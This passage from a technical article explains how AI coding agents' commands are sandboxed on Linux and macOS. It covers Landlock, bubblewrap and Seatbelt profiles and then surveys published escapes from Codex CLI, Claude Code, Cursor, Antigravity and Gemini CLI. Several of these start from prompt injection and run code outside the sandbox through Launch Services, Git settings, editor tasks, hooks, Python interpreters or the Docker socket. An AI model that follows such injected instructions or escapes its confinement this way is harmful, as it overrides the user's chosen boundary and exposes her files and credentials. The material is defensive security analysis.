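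| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets, which have no path | Always allowed |
| 7 | 6.15 | Choice of which refusals to log | – |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying rules to all threads of a process | Only the calling thread and its children |
| 9 | 7.1 | Connections to Unix sockets that have a path | Always allowed |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP traffic, by port number; silencing chosen log entries | UDP always allowed |
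| 11 | After 7.2 | Setting no_new_privs only if the rules take effect | A separate step |
| 12 | After 7.2 | Use of capabilities and namespaces | Not restricted by Landlock |

Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2 stops at ABI 10, while the October 2026 edition describes ABI 12. The controls on capabilities and namespaces are very new. In late July, Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, was still asking another kernel developer for a review. Distributions also add features to older kernels, so a launcher should query the running kernel for its Landlock ABI version rather than infer it from the kernel's version number.

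On a kernel with only ABI 1 or 2, Landlock could stop a process from opening a file for writing but not from emptying it. Until ABI 9, it also couldn't stop a command from connecting to the SSH agent's socket.

Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock features the running kernel supports. His sample code prints a message and continues if Landlock is missing. This is reasonable for an image viewer that restricts itself as a precaution, because it would otherwise run with no protection. For an agent's commands, the same choice can leave the user without the boundary she is relying on. A launcher for untrusted code should determine which Landlock version its policy needs and refuse to start if the kernel doesn't support it.

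Even the newest version of Landlock doesn't control several families of system calls that act on files: `chdir`, `stat`, `flock`, `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr`, `utime`, `fcntl` and `access`. A command can use `stat` to learn that a file exists, how large it is and when it last changed, without permission to read it. It can also use `chmod` to change the permission bits of the developer's files outside the workspace. The models in Lim and Neo's test tried `chmod`, among other steps, when they met a read-only file. Changing the permission bits doesn't override Landlock's rules, but it can expose a private file to other accounts or stop a program from working. Mounts close much of this gap, because a read-only mount blocks `chmod` and neither call can reach a file that the mounts hide.

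Landlock also doesn't restrict access through files that the process opened before applying the rules. OverlayFS shows several directories as one, but rules on those directories don't apply to the combined view, so the launcher has to write rules for the paths that the command will use.

### What renaming and linking do to the rules

SELinux controls access to a file using a label stored with it, while AppArmor uses the file's path. Landlock's approach is between the two, because its rules are attached to directories and apply to everything beneath them.

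SELinux and AppArmor treat a moved file differently. If the developer moves a private document into a workspace on the same filesystem, the document keeps its SELinux label, so a policy that barred the agent from private documents still applies. Under AppArmor, the agent can read the document because its path is now in the workspace. Landlock and a bind mount give the same result as AppArmor. The developer may want the agent to have access, since she moved the file there herself. With SELinux, she would have to change the label before the agent could read it. A copy is a new file, so SELinux normally gives it a label based on its new directory.

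A sandboxed command could try to gain access to a file by moving it to a directory where the command has more rights. Landlock compares the rights in the two directories and blocks the move if the command would gain any right over the file. The kernel returns the error that normally means the two paths are on different filesystems. `mv` then tries to copy the file and delete the original, which works only if the sandbox allows both steps.

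A hard link is a second name for the same file. SELinux labels the file itself, so both names have the same protection. AppArmor has to restrict the creation of hard links, and it requires that the new name give no more access than the old one. A symbolic link contains only the path of another file. In all these systems, the kernel follows the link and then checks the target, so a symbolic link in the workspace that points to the SSH key doesn't help a sandboxed command read the key.

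| Mechanism | Rule belongs to | File moves to another directory | New hard link | Symbolic link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | The file's label | Label stays the same | Same label under both names | Kernel checks the target's label |
| AppArmor | The path | Rules for the new path apply | New name may not give more access | Kernel checks the target's path |
| Landlock | A directory and what lies below | Kernel refuses if the file would gain rights | Kernel refuses if the file would gain rights | Kernel checks the target's location |
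| Bind mount | The mounted directory | Kernel refuses direct moves between mounts | Kernel refuses links between mounts | Link leads only to files in the sandbox's view |

These checks apply when a confined process creates the link, so they don't affect links that already existed. For example, the JavaScript package manager pnpm often hard-links files from a shared store into each project. With a bind mount or Landlock, if a command edits such a file in place in its writable workspace, the change also appears in the store and in every other project that links to the file. Copying packages into the workspace avoids this but uses more disk space.

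Landlock's check on moves had a flaw dating back to ABI 1. The check relied on the kernel finding every relevant rule between a file and the root of its mount. The kernel could miss rules when someone moved a directory out of the part of the tree exposed by a bind mount, and a process could then gain rights by renaming or linking files. Kernels with the fix, which Salaün lists as erratum 3, check both the directory's real location and the location of the mount.

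For a single developer, the choice between these mechanisms depends mostly on who can set them up. SELinux and AppArmor policies need an administrator, while an agent program can start bubblewrap or apply Landlock by itself. On a machine that already uses SELinux, bubblewrap can also start the command under an SELinux label that the caller chooses, so the system's policy restricts the command too.

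### How Codex CLI and Claude Code build their sandboxes

Codex originally confined commands on Linux with Landlock. A March 2026 description of its code, hosted by Mintlify, still presents bubblewrap as an optional replacement for Landlock. By May, OpenAI's *Sandbox* told Linux users to install bubblewrap first.

According to Mintlify, Codex's newer design mounts the whole disk read-only, makes the workspace writable, and then puts read-only mounts over `.git` and `.codex`, which holds the project's Codex settings. If a protected path is missing or is a symbolic link, Codex mounts `/dev/null` there so the command can't create or redirect the path. Codex also sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter for network calls. This account comes from outside OpenAI and dates from when the design was still changing, so the details may be out of date.

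Claude Code has a similar default, letting commands write to the working directory, but it treats Git differently. If the working directory is a linked worktree (a second checkout of the same repository), commands can also write to the main repository's `.git` directory, except for its hooks and configuration. An agent can therefore commit from inside the sandbox, whereas Codex makes `.git` read-only, so a commit has to run outside the sandbox.

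| | Codex CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Default reads | Whole disk | Whole disk except certain directories; SSH and AWS credentials remain readable |
| Default writes | Workspace | Working directory |
| Protected from writes inside the workspace | `.git`, `.codex` | Claude Code's settings files; Git hooks and configuration of a linked worktree |
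| Bubblewrap missing | Warns at startup and tries a bundled helper | Warns and runs commands without a sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain points) and MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). Anthropic says this sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended runs and recommends putting all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

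The seccomp filter in Claude Code is also optional. It blocks connections to Unix sockets, which bubblewrap alone doesn't do when the whole disk is visible. A user who installs bubblewrap without the filter may therefore have a working sandbox in which commands can still connect to Docker's control socket.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Bubblewrap can fail even when it is installed. Ubuntu 24.04 uses AppArmor to stop most programs from creating user namespaces, because these have often exposed kernel flaws. Bubblewrap needs a user namespace, so it fails until an administrator loads a profile that lets it create one. Anthropic's instructions cover Ubuntu 24.04 and all later releases, while OpenAI says that Ubuntu 25.04 already includes a suitable profile. The administrator could instead turn off the restriction for the whole machine, but this would let every program create user namespaces.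 OpenAI suggests doing so only if the profile doesn't work.

Bubblewrap also usually fails inside an unprivileged container, because it can't mount a fresh `/proc` there. Claude Code has a mode for this case that reuses the container's `/proc`, which lets the sandboxed command see the container's other processes. Anthropic warns that this mode considerably weakens the sandbox and advises using it only where the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

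If the sandbox fails to start, Anthropic's Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unconfined. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is stricter. It refuses to start if its settings file is invalid, and if the default file doesn't exist, it blocks the network and nearly all writes. Continuing after a warning is easier for new users, but the warning is easy to miss, and in an automated job there may be nobody to read it. Users who rely on the sandbox should set `failIfUnavailable` to true, which keeps Claude Code from starting without it.

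A second setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, should then be false. Otherwise, when a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may ask to run it outside. An organisation can impose both settings on its developers, but it can't stop them from adding to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex warns at startup when bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create a user namespace. The documentation doesn't specify whether commands still run in those cases, so anyone who depends on the boundary should test it by attempting a forbidden write on the machine they plan to use.

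### The right mechanism with the wrong directory

A sandbox can also start correctly but allow writes in the wrong directory. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in Codex CLI. The model can choose a working directory for each command, such as a subdirectory with its own tests. Versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use this directory as the sandbox's writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session.

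In the terms used above, this is a policy escape. The kernel correctly allowed writes in the directory that Codex had named, but Codex was wrong to trust the source of that name. A model acting on a prompt injection could have chosen the home directory, and the tests would then have run in a sandbox that let them change the shell's start-up files. OSV lists the consequences as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission.

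OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of the editor extension. Codex now derives the boundary from the folder where the user started the session. It resolves that folder to its real path first, so that a symbolic link or `..` can't make the boundary point somewhere else. Any launcher may let the model decide where a command starts, but it must take the writable directories from the user or from settings that the sandboxed commands can't change.

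The flaw didn't affect Codex's network block, so a command that could write to the wrong directory still couldn't send the developer's files to another machine directly. But if it changed a start-up file, the next terminal she opened would run the new lines outside the sandbox, with her normal network access.

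## Writing a sandbox profile on macOS

On macOS, a launcher can't build a smaller directory tree for a command as bubblewrap does. The command runs on the full filesystem, and the profile that Seatbelt enforces determines which files the sandbox lets it access. Seatbelt comes with macOS, so users of Codex and Claude Code don't need to install a separate sandbox. About 60% of the agent users in Prasakis's survey worked on macOS, and he lists Nono, Fence and Agent Safehouse among the open-source agent sandboxes that use Seatbelt.

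### From rules to a decision in the kernel

A profile is a text file in the Sandbox Profile Language (SBPL), which is based on the programming language Scheme. Apple doesn't document how the system processes this file. *SandBlaster* (Deaconescu, Deshotels et al., 2016) describes the process, based on reverse engineering iOS, which shares its kernel with macOS.

Each rule consists of a decision (allow or deny), an operation and usually one or more filters. An operation is a kind of request, such as `file-read*`, which covers reading a file's contents and its metadata, such as size and dates. The filter `literal` matches one path, `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it, and `regex` matches a pattern. If a rule lists several filters, the rule applies if any of them matches, unless `require-all` combines them.

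Before the command starts, a system library compiles the profile into a graph for each operation. Each node holds one filter and two links. The kernel follows one link if the filter matches and the other if it doesn't, until it reaches "allow" or "deny". If no rule for `file-read*` matches, the kernel tries the broader operation `file*` and then the profile's default. These graphs can get large; in the profile that iOS 7.1.2 applied to ordinary apps, the graph for reading file contents had 507 nodes and 1,009 links.

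The kernel attaches the compiled profile to the process and its children. When one of them tries to open a file, the kernel calls a hook in TrustedBSD, the macOS counterpart to the Linux security module framework. Apple's sandbox kernel extension then follows the profile's graph and returns the decision. As on Linux, a profile can't grant access that the ordinary file permissions deny.

If two rules for an operation match the same request, the later one decides, so an exception belongs after the general rule. Deaconescu and colleagues give an example in which a rule denying one file comes before a rule allowing its whole directory, and they expect the kernel to refuse the file. But the compiled form they print checks the later rule first, which would allow the file. Because the order is easy to get wrong, whoever writes the profile should test each exception.

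### A profile for one build

Suppose the developer's project is at `/Users/ana/parser` on a Mac. The following profile is a starting point for running its tests:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)

(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec
  (subpath "/bin") (subpath "/usr/bin")
  (subpath "/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools")
  (subpath "/Users/ana/parser"))
(allow signal (target same-sandbox))

(allow file-read-metadata
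  (literal "/Users") (literal "/Users/ana")
  (literal "/tmp") (literal "/var") (literal "/etc"))
(allow file-read*
  (literal "/") (literal "/dev/null") (literal "/dev/urandom")
  (subpath "/bin") (subpath "/usr") (subpath "/private/etc")
  (subpath "/System/Library")
  (subpath "/System/Volumes/Preboot/Cryptexes")
  (subpath "/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools")
  (subpath "/private/tmp/parser-build")
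  (subpath "/Users/ana/parser"))

(allow file-write*
  (literal "/dev/null")
  (subpath "/private/tmp/parser-build")
  (subpath "/Users/ana/parser"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/parser/.git"))

(allow sysctl-read)
(allow mach-lookup
  (global-name "com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo"))
```

She can apply it with `sandbox-exec -f parser.sb make test`. The profile has to be outside the workspace, or the tests could rewrite it for the next run. A real build will probably need a few more rules, depending on the compiler and the macOS version.

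**Default.** The line `(deny default)` refuses every operation that no later rule allows.

**Processes.** `make` has to start compilers, shells and the test programs it has just built. The `process-exec` rule lists their directories, but it adds less protection than it seems to, because every new program inherits the same profile. The `signal` rule lets the test runner stop its own child processes but not kill the developer's editor.

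The profile allows programs to read the system's libraries, the compiler and the project. It has no rule for the SSH key or the publishing token, so the kernel blocks programs from opening them. Programs also need to read metadata for the directories above the project, but they don't need to list their contents. The paths begin with `/private` because `/tmp` and `/etc` are symbolic links into that directory, and Seatbelt compares the real path with the rule.

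Commands can write to the project and to one temporary directory, which the launcher should set as `TMPDIR`. The rule protecting `.git` comes last so that it overrides the rule allowing writes to the project. Protecting a file deeper in the project would be harder, because a path rule protects a location and the profile must also stop commands from renaming the directories above the file.

**Network.** The profile has no network rules, so commands can't connect to anything. Seatbelt treats a connection to a Unix socket as outbound network traffic, so the default also blocks the SSH agent's and Docker's sockets, which a Linux network namespace doesn't. An egress proxy would need one extra rule allowing a single port on the local machine.

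**System services.** A macOS program does much of its work by sending messages to services that run outside the sandbox. The `mach-lookup` operation controls which services the program can find by name. This profile allows only the service that translates user IDs into names. A profile can import `system.sb`, Apple's file of common rules, but doing so also allows services that the developer hasn't chosen.

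Some protections from the bubblewrap command line have no equivalent in a Seatbelt profile. For example, Seatbelt doesn't clear environment variables, so the launcher has to remove any tokens from them before starting the command.

### Starting from permission instead

A profile can also begin with `(allow default)` and list what it forbids. Suppose the developer denies writes outside the project, all network access and reads of `~/.ssh`. This seems to work as well as the longer profile for the cases she thought of, but it allows any request her rules don't cover.

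| Request | With `(deny default)` | With `(allow default)` |
|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | Refused | Refused by a rule |
| Read a publishing token elsewhere in the home directory | Refused | Allowed |
| Ask a system service to open an application | Refused | Allowed |
| Mount a filesystem | Refused | Allowed |
| Use an operation that Apple adds next year | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a compiler in an unusual directory | Refused, and the build fails | Allowed |

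The last row shows why developers like the permissive version. Omitting a rule from that version causes no error, so the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, while an omission from a deny-by-default profile usually breaks a build and gets fixed.

To write a complete list of exceptions, the developer would have to know every operation in macOS, every service that accepts messages, and how they interact. The list also goes out of date as Apple adds operations. An unofficial guide to Mac OS X 10.6.8 covered 59 operations, and Deaconescu and colleagues counted 88 in iOS 6 and 125 in iOS 9.3. Apple's own profiles mostly deny by default, including 103 of the 121 built into iOS 9.3.1.

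A profile can mix the two approaches. If it begins with `(deny default)` but then allows `file-read*` without a filter, it allows reads by default. Anthropic's default policy for Claude Code has this effect.

### Antigravity's profile

Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, ran its agent's commands under a sandbox profile that began with `(allow default)`. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Lisichkin's team at the security company Pillar Security escaped the sandbox in build 1.15.8.

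The escape used Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications. Programs it starts don't inherit the caller's sandbox, so macOS tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services blocks programs that carry the tag. But some filesystems can't store the tag. Antigravity's profile didn't prevent a command from mounting one of these filesystems, creating an untagged program there, and using Launch Services to run it outside the sandbox.

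The program then ran with the user's ordinary rights. In Pillar's demonstration, it changed the shell's startup file and connected to the internet, both of which the profile was supposed to prevent. Apple had fixed a related flaw, CVE-2023-32364, in July 2023. According to Lisichkin, the fix didn't help here because it relied on restrictions that an allow-by-default profile leaves out.

The attack worked only with the terminal sandbox on, Secure Mode off, and commands set to run without approval. Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest configuration, is on by default. Lisichkin argues that the people most exposed are those who turned on the sandbox so they could stop worrying. Secure Mode hasn't been reliable protection either, since in April Lisichkin reported a separate flaw in a file-search tool that bypassed Secure Mode (*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*,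 2026).

Google accepted the July report as valid but downgraded it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google considered the flaw difficult to exploit, because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. Cohen and colleagues list fixes for their Cursor and Codex findings, most of which involved host programs acting on files in the workspace, but they list none for this flaw.

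Google's reasoning is about how many users are at risk, which the required settings do reduce. It is a weaker argument about the sandbox itself, which is there for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded.

Lisichkin concludes that only a deny-by-default profile counts as a sandbox, and that even this is the wrong design if the agent shares the host's kernel. Pillar sells security software for developers' machines, so it has an interest in finding built-in sandboxes inadequate. Still, the escape worked because the profile lacked a rule, and a profile that began with `(deny default)` would have blocked the mount.

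### sandbox-exec and the App Sandbox

Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago, but Lisichkin says coding agents on macOS almost always rely on it. It is the easiest way to apply a custom profile to an arbitrary command. SBPL has no official reference, so people who write profiles learn it from unofficial guides and the profiles that ship with macOS.

The supported alternative for applications is the App Sandbox. It is one use of the general sandboxing system, as wts.dev's *DirtyDict* explains. An app's developer requests rights such as network access through entitlements, which are entries in the app's code signature. Changing the entitlements after signing invalidates the signature.

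| | `sandbox-exec` | App Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the policy | Whoever launches the command | The app's developer |
| When | At each launch | When the developer signs the app |
| How | Rules in SBPL | Entitlements that Apple defines |
| Access to the user's files | Paths named in the profile | The app's own directory and files the user selects |
| Status | Deprecated | Supported, and required in the Mac App Store |

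Entitlements suit a word processor better than an agent, because an agent's workspace changes between sessions and the agent runs compilers and scripts that its developer never signed. With `sandbox-exec`, the launcher can write a new profile for each command.

The deprecation is more a maintenance risk than an immediate security problem. Apple probably won't remove the enforcement, because its own software has depended on the same language. RET2 (2018) reproduces rules from the profile for Safari's web-content process, including rules that give it read-only access to fonts and dictionaries. But Apple could drop the command or change the language without warning.

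A process under one Seatbelt profile usually can't apply another. Build tools that start their own sandbox, such as Swift's package manager, may therefore fail when an agent runs them in its sandbox. The user then has to turn off the tool's sandbox or run the build outside the agent's sandbox.

### Services that act for a sandboxed caller

In many macOS sandbox escapes, the sandboxed program sends a request to a service outside the sandbox, and the service does something the program couldn't do itself. This doesn't require breaking the kernel's check. The service is supposed to check which program sent the request.

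Launch Services has caused several of these escapes. Since 2022 it has taken into account whether its caller is sandboxed. Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) says this change stopped a group of earlier attacks, including CVE-2021-30864 and CVE-2022-26706.

Other services didn't check their callers properly. Computest Sector 7's *Sandbox escape + privilege escalation in StorePrivilegedTaskService* (2021) gives one likely reason. Apple's template for helper services doesn't include a check, because an unsandboxed app almost never gains anything by connecting to another app's helper service. That reasoning doesn't hold for a privileged Apple service, because a sandboxed caller can gain a lot by connecting to it.

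A service that checks its caller can still identify the wrong program. Computest Sector 7's *Don't Talk All at Once!* (2023) warns against relying on the caller's process ID, because a different program may be running under that ID by the time the service looks it up. An audit token is safer because it includes a version number that changes when a new program starts, but the function that returned the token wasn't part of Apple's public API.

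Some fixes have been too narrow. Researchers at the 2017 Pwn2Own hacking contest exploited a flaw in the disk management service. *macOS Vulnerabilities Hiding in plain sight* reports that the same mistake in adjacent code allowed a full sandbox escape. wts.dev traces several CVEs in the spell-checking service to a failure to confine file paths.

In November 2024, Mickey Jin presented a survey of these weaknesses at a conference in Seoul. He had found more than ten new ones, many in services that Apple apparently never expected a sandboxed app to contact. Security.NL's *Onderzoeker weet Apples macOS-sandbox keer op keer te omzeilen* (2024) reports that Apple had patched several of them earlier that month.

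Apple patched more sandbox escapes in 2025, including two that involved quarantine, the mark macOS puts on files from untrusted sources. Apple added checks to fix both. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-31189* lists macOS 13.7.5, 14.7.5 and 15.4 as the fixed versions, and Intruder lists 15.5 for CVE-2025-31244.

For an agent's commands, the best protection against this class of problem is to allow only a few services under `mach-lookup`, because a command can't misuse a service that the profile prevents it from finding.

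### Tokens that give access to files

An app in the App Sandbox has to open documents that its developer couldn't list in advance. When the user picks a file in the Open dialog, an unsandboxed service gives the app a token called a sandbox extension. The token contains the file's path, the permitted access and an authentication code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The kernel generates a new key each time the computer starts, so the token stops working after a restart.

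Apps that need to remember the user's choice for longer use security-scoped bookmarks. A system process, ScopedBookmarkAgent, checks the token and issues a bookmark signed with a lasting key. It later exchanges the bookmark for a new token without asking the user again. The signing key for each app is

*k* = HMAC-SHA256(*s*, app identifier),

where *s* is a secret in the keychain, the macOS password store. The app identifier is public, so the scheme depends entirely on *s*.

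In April 2024, Microsoft found that a sandboxed app could not read the secret in the keychain but could replace it with its own. ScopedBookmarkAgent would then accept bookmarks forged by the app, which could use them to reach files the user had never selected and then escape the sandbox. The flaw affected any sandboxed app that used these bookmarks, although an attack through Microsoft Office would have been complex and required macros to be enabled.

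Apple released a fix on 31 March 2025 and described the flaw more mildly than Microsoft did. Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 31191* reproduces Apple's statement that an app "may be able to access sensitive user data", with no mention of a sandbox escape. The build command's profile should block this route because it doesn't allow contact with the keychain or bookmark services.

### Faults in the profiles themselves

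The rules can also allow too much even when every service works correctly, as happened with Antigravity's missing rule. Microsoft Word's sandbox once let the app write to the LaunchAgents directory, which holds configuration files for programs that macOS starts when the user logs in. Those programs are child processes of the system launcher, so they don't inherit Word's sandbox. Microsoft says it denied writes to this and similar directories after someone reported the flaw.

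Researchers need readable profiles to find such faults systematically. Apple stores its built-in iOS profiles in compiled form, and SandBlaster translates them back into SBPL. Deaconescu and colleagues collected the names of operations and filters from a system library, compiled test profiles that used them, and compared the results with the binary format. They then converted the graphs in Apple's compiled profiles for iOS 7, 8 and 9 back into rules.

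In *SandScout*, Deshotels, Deaconescu and colleagues (2016) used the tool to examine the profile that iOS 9.0.2 applied to all third-party apps. They translated the profile into 1,520 logical facts, each recording an operation it allowed and the conditions for it. They then searched for facts that broke one of three requirements and tested the results on a phone.

| Requirement | Facts that broke it | Exploitable facts | Exploitable paths |
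|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps can't freely change system files | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Apps need a special right to read system files among the user's data | 39 | 3 | 2 |
| Apps can't pass data to each other through system files | 20 | 8 | 4 |

The search reduced 1,520 facts to few enough to check by hand. It led to seven classes of attack, which also worked on an unmodified device running iOS 9.3.1. For example, apps could read the user's map search history or fill the disk with data that remained after the user deleted the app.

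An attack on iOS shows how hard it is to fix a profile with a single rule. An app with permission to use the contacts database could create a hard link to it and keep its access after the user withdrew permission. Apple added an operation for creating hard links, and the iOS 9.1 profile denied it in the contacts directory. But the app could still move that directory to a path the rule didn't cover. Apple then planned to have a separate process handle access to contacts.

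Apps could also see the metadata of all directories, such as dates and sizes, and work out from it when the user had taken a photo. The build profile above therefore allows metadata lookups only on named directories.

These counts describe iOS in 2015 and 2016 and are not an estimate for macOS today. Apple said that iOS 10 would fix most of the flaws. The method still applies to any profile with readable rules, including one written by an agent's developer.

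### What outsiders cannot check

Apple publishes much of the kernel's source code, including the framework that calls the hooks, but not the source of the sandbox extension that allows or denies each operation. Outsiders can see where the kernel calls the hooks but can't read the code to confirm that the extension handles each operation and filter as a profile's author expects.

Decompiling helps, but Deshotels and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved their reconstructed rules equivalent to Apple's originals. In two cases their test phone allowed more than the decompiled profile did. They suspected either a decompiler error or a side effect of removing the phone's own restrictions for the test, but couldn't tell which. They also depended on decryption keys that other people had extracted from Apple's firmware. They left messages to services out of their analysis because the profile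 shows only which services an app can contact, not what those services will do for it.

Security notices don't fill the gap. stack.watch's *macOS Sequoia 15.4* lists another sandbox escape, CVE-2025-24284, under "Protection Mechanism Failure". That category covers missing, inadequate and unused protections, so a developer can't tell from it whether her profile would have blocked the attack. She can install the update and test which requests her profile blocks on her version of macOS, but those tests won't reveal unreported flaws in services.

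## Protecting files that programs outside the sandbox will act on

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt can keep an agent's commands from writing outside the workspace, but they don't control what host programs do with the files inside it. The developer's editor, Git client and agent program read files in the workspace, and some of those files specify programs for them to run.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its caller and mistakenly uses them for the caller. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler overwrote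 it.

Claude Code had a similar flaw. Its shell commands run in the sandbox, while its built-in file tools run outside. In versions before 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The command couldn't write through the link, but if Claude Code later wrote to a path under the link, its unsandboxed process followed it and changed files outside the workspace without asking the user. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) points out that neither the command nor the unsandboxed process could have done this alone. An attacker needed a prompt injection to start the attack, and could potentially run code outside the sandbox.

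Checking the path before each write often fails, for two reasons that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks describe in their conference talk *Bad Vibes*. A sandboxed command can change a symbolic link in the path after the check and before the write. Also, if the file doesn't exist yet, the function that resolves links returns an error, and most agents then used the unresolved path and missed the link. Having the kernel check the path and open the file in one step is safer. On Linux, the `openat2` system call can refuse any path that leads out of a given directory.

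### Project files that start programs

Project files have long controlled how developers' machines build, test and check code. Editors and Git act on many of these files without asking the user, which made more sense when people wrote them. Pillar Security found four cases where an agent wrote such a file and a host program then ran a program the agent had chosen.

One sandbox escape involved Python virtual environments, which are directories that hold a project's packages and its Python interpreter. The AI code editor Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which searches each project for virtual environments and runs every interpreter it finds to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced an interpreter could get its own code run there. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that blocking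 writes to `.venv` would not have helped, because the extension recognises an environment by the files in it, whatever the directory is called. He recommends turning off the automatic search, or protecting the interpreters and the marker files that identify an environment wherever they are.

Git caused a similar problem because a repository's settings can name a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed, so even `git status` can start a program. Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to `.git/config`, but Git can keep its settings in a directory with another name. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Cursor's Git extension detected a new repository of this kind and ran Git on it outside the sandbox. Cursor had already fixed a simpler version of the problem, listed by Intruder as CVE-2026-26268, which let agents write Git settings and hooks in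 versions before 2.5.

For compatibility with Claude Code, Cursor also read the file in a project's `.claude` directory where Claude Code users can define hooks. An agent in Cursor could therefore write a hook that Cursor ran outside the sandbox at the end of the agent's turn. Cohen (2026) argues in *The hook was already in the workspace* that files read for compatibility need the same protection as a product's own settings.

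Antigravity's weakness was in the `.vscode` directory, where editors based on VS Code keep tasks, which are commands the editor can run. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Antigravity's write tools blocked `.git` and certain names under `.vscode`. The blocklist evidently had a gap, because the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically.

Asking the developer whether she trusts a project doesn't solve this, because she answers when she opens the folder and the agent changes the files afterwards.

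### A command trusted by its name

In Codex CLI, the sandbox didn't apply to the harmful write, because Codex ran commands from a list it considered safe outside the sandbox and without approval. The list included several Git commands that normally only display information. One of them, `git show`, has an option that writes its output to a file. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this option to change the repository's Git settings, so that Git started the attacker's program the next time the developer compared her files, which she would probably do to review the agent's work.

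The staff who first assessed the report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0, four weeks after the report. Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) says Codex now inspects a command's arguments and requires approval unless the command only reads. This check has some of the weaknesses of a denylist, because someone has to know every option that can write a file or start a program. Running even harmless-looking commands in the sandbox avoids that problem.

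### Services that do the work themselves

A sandboxed command can also exploit a confused deputy, a more privileged program that acts on its behalf, without writing a file first. The service behind Docker's control socket normally runs as root on Linux, so AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) treats access to the socket as full control of the machine. Docker's documentation says that only trusted users should control the service. The AI-Jail sandbox tool now withholds access to Docker unless the user requests it, and warns users who do.

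On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs its service in a Linux virtual machine and shares the user's home directory with it. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) had agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI use Docker to start a container with full privileges inside that virtual machine. The container could read and change the user's whole home directory through the share.

All three products used deny-by-default Seatbelt profiles. These profiles control requests from the agent's process, but Docker made the changes from its own process. The attack needed network access, which Cursor's users have to turn on.

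Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report and agreed that Codex shouldn't behave this way, but classified the report as informational. OpenAI said Codex now denies access to Unix sockets unless the active profile allows it. Google's Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

Docker is the best-known example, but Cohen and colleagues also mention build services, language servers, phone emulators and local databases. If the developer has started a build service in her own terminal, it may run builds outside the sandbox for a sandboxed client that can connect to it. The launcher therefore has to block access to these services' sockets too. If the agent's tests need containers, the developer can give it a separate Docker service in a virtual machine that shares none of her directories.

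### How the vendors responded

The table covers the six findings above. Pillar's series also includes Antigravity's allow-by-default macOS profile.

| Finding | Product | Assumption that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Cursor | Workspace files are only data | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git settings elsewhere | Cursor | Git's settings are always in `.git` | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Claude Code hooks | Cursor | Another product's settings are harmless | Fixed in 3.0.0; CVE-2026-48124 |
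| Editor task | Antigravity | The list of dangerous files was complete | Accepted but downgraded; no fix listed |
| Git command | Codex CLI | A command's name shows what it does | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Docker socket | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Limiting the agent's process limits its effects | Fixed by Cursor; informational for OpenAI; documented, according to Google |

Pillar's post describes the CVE for the Python flaw as pending, but the US National Vulnerability Database now has an entry for it, *CVE-2026-73217*, which gives the fixed version. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors have patched. That would be every company that makes the four tools, but Pillar's posts report fixes from only two, Cursor and OpenAI.

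Pillar sells monitoring software that records which files an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them, and whether that program then executed something. Cohen and colleagues claim that every escape in the series produces this sequence, but they present no test of the product. Such a record would help someone investigate an attack, but only after the attacker's program has run.

Vendors confirmed most of the flaws Pillar reported. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman independently found the same kinds of problems, although their employer, like Pillar, sells security products. They count 43 reports about file access in coding agents and 13 sandbox escapes across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Only one of the 13 escapes had received a CVE number, so a product with few CVEs may have as many flaws as one with a long list.

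### Why path rules miss files

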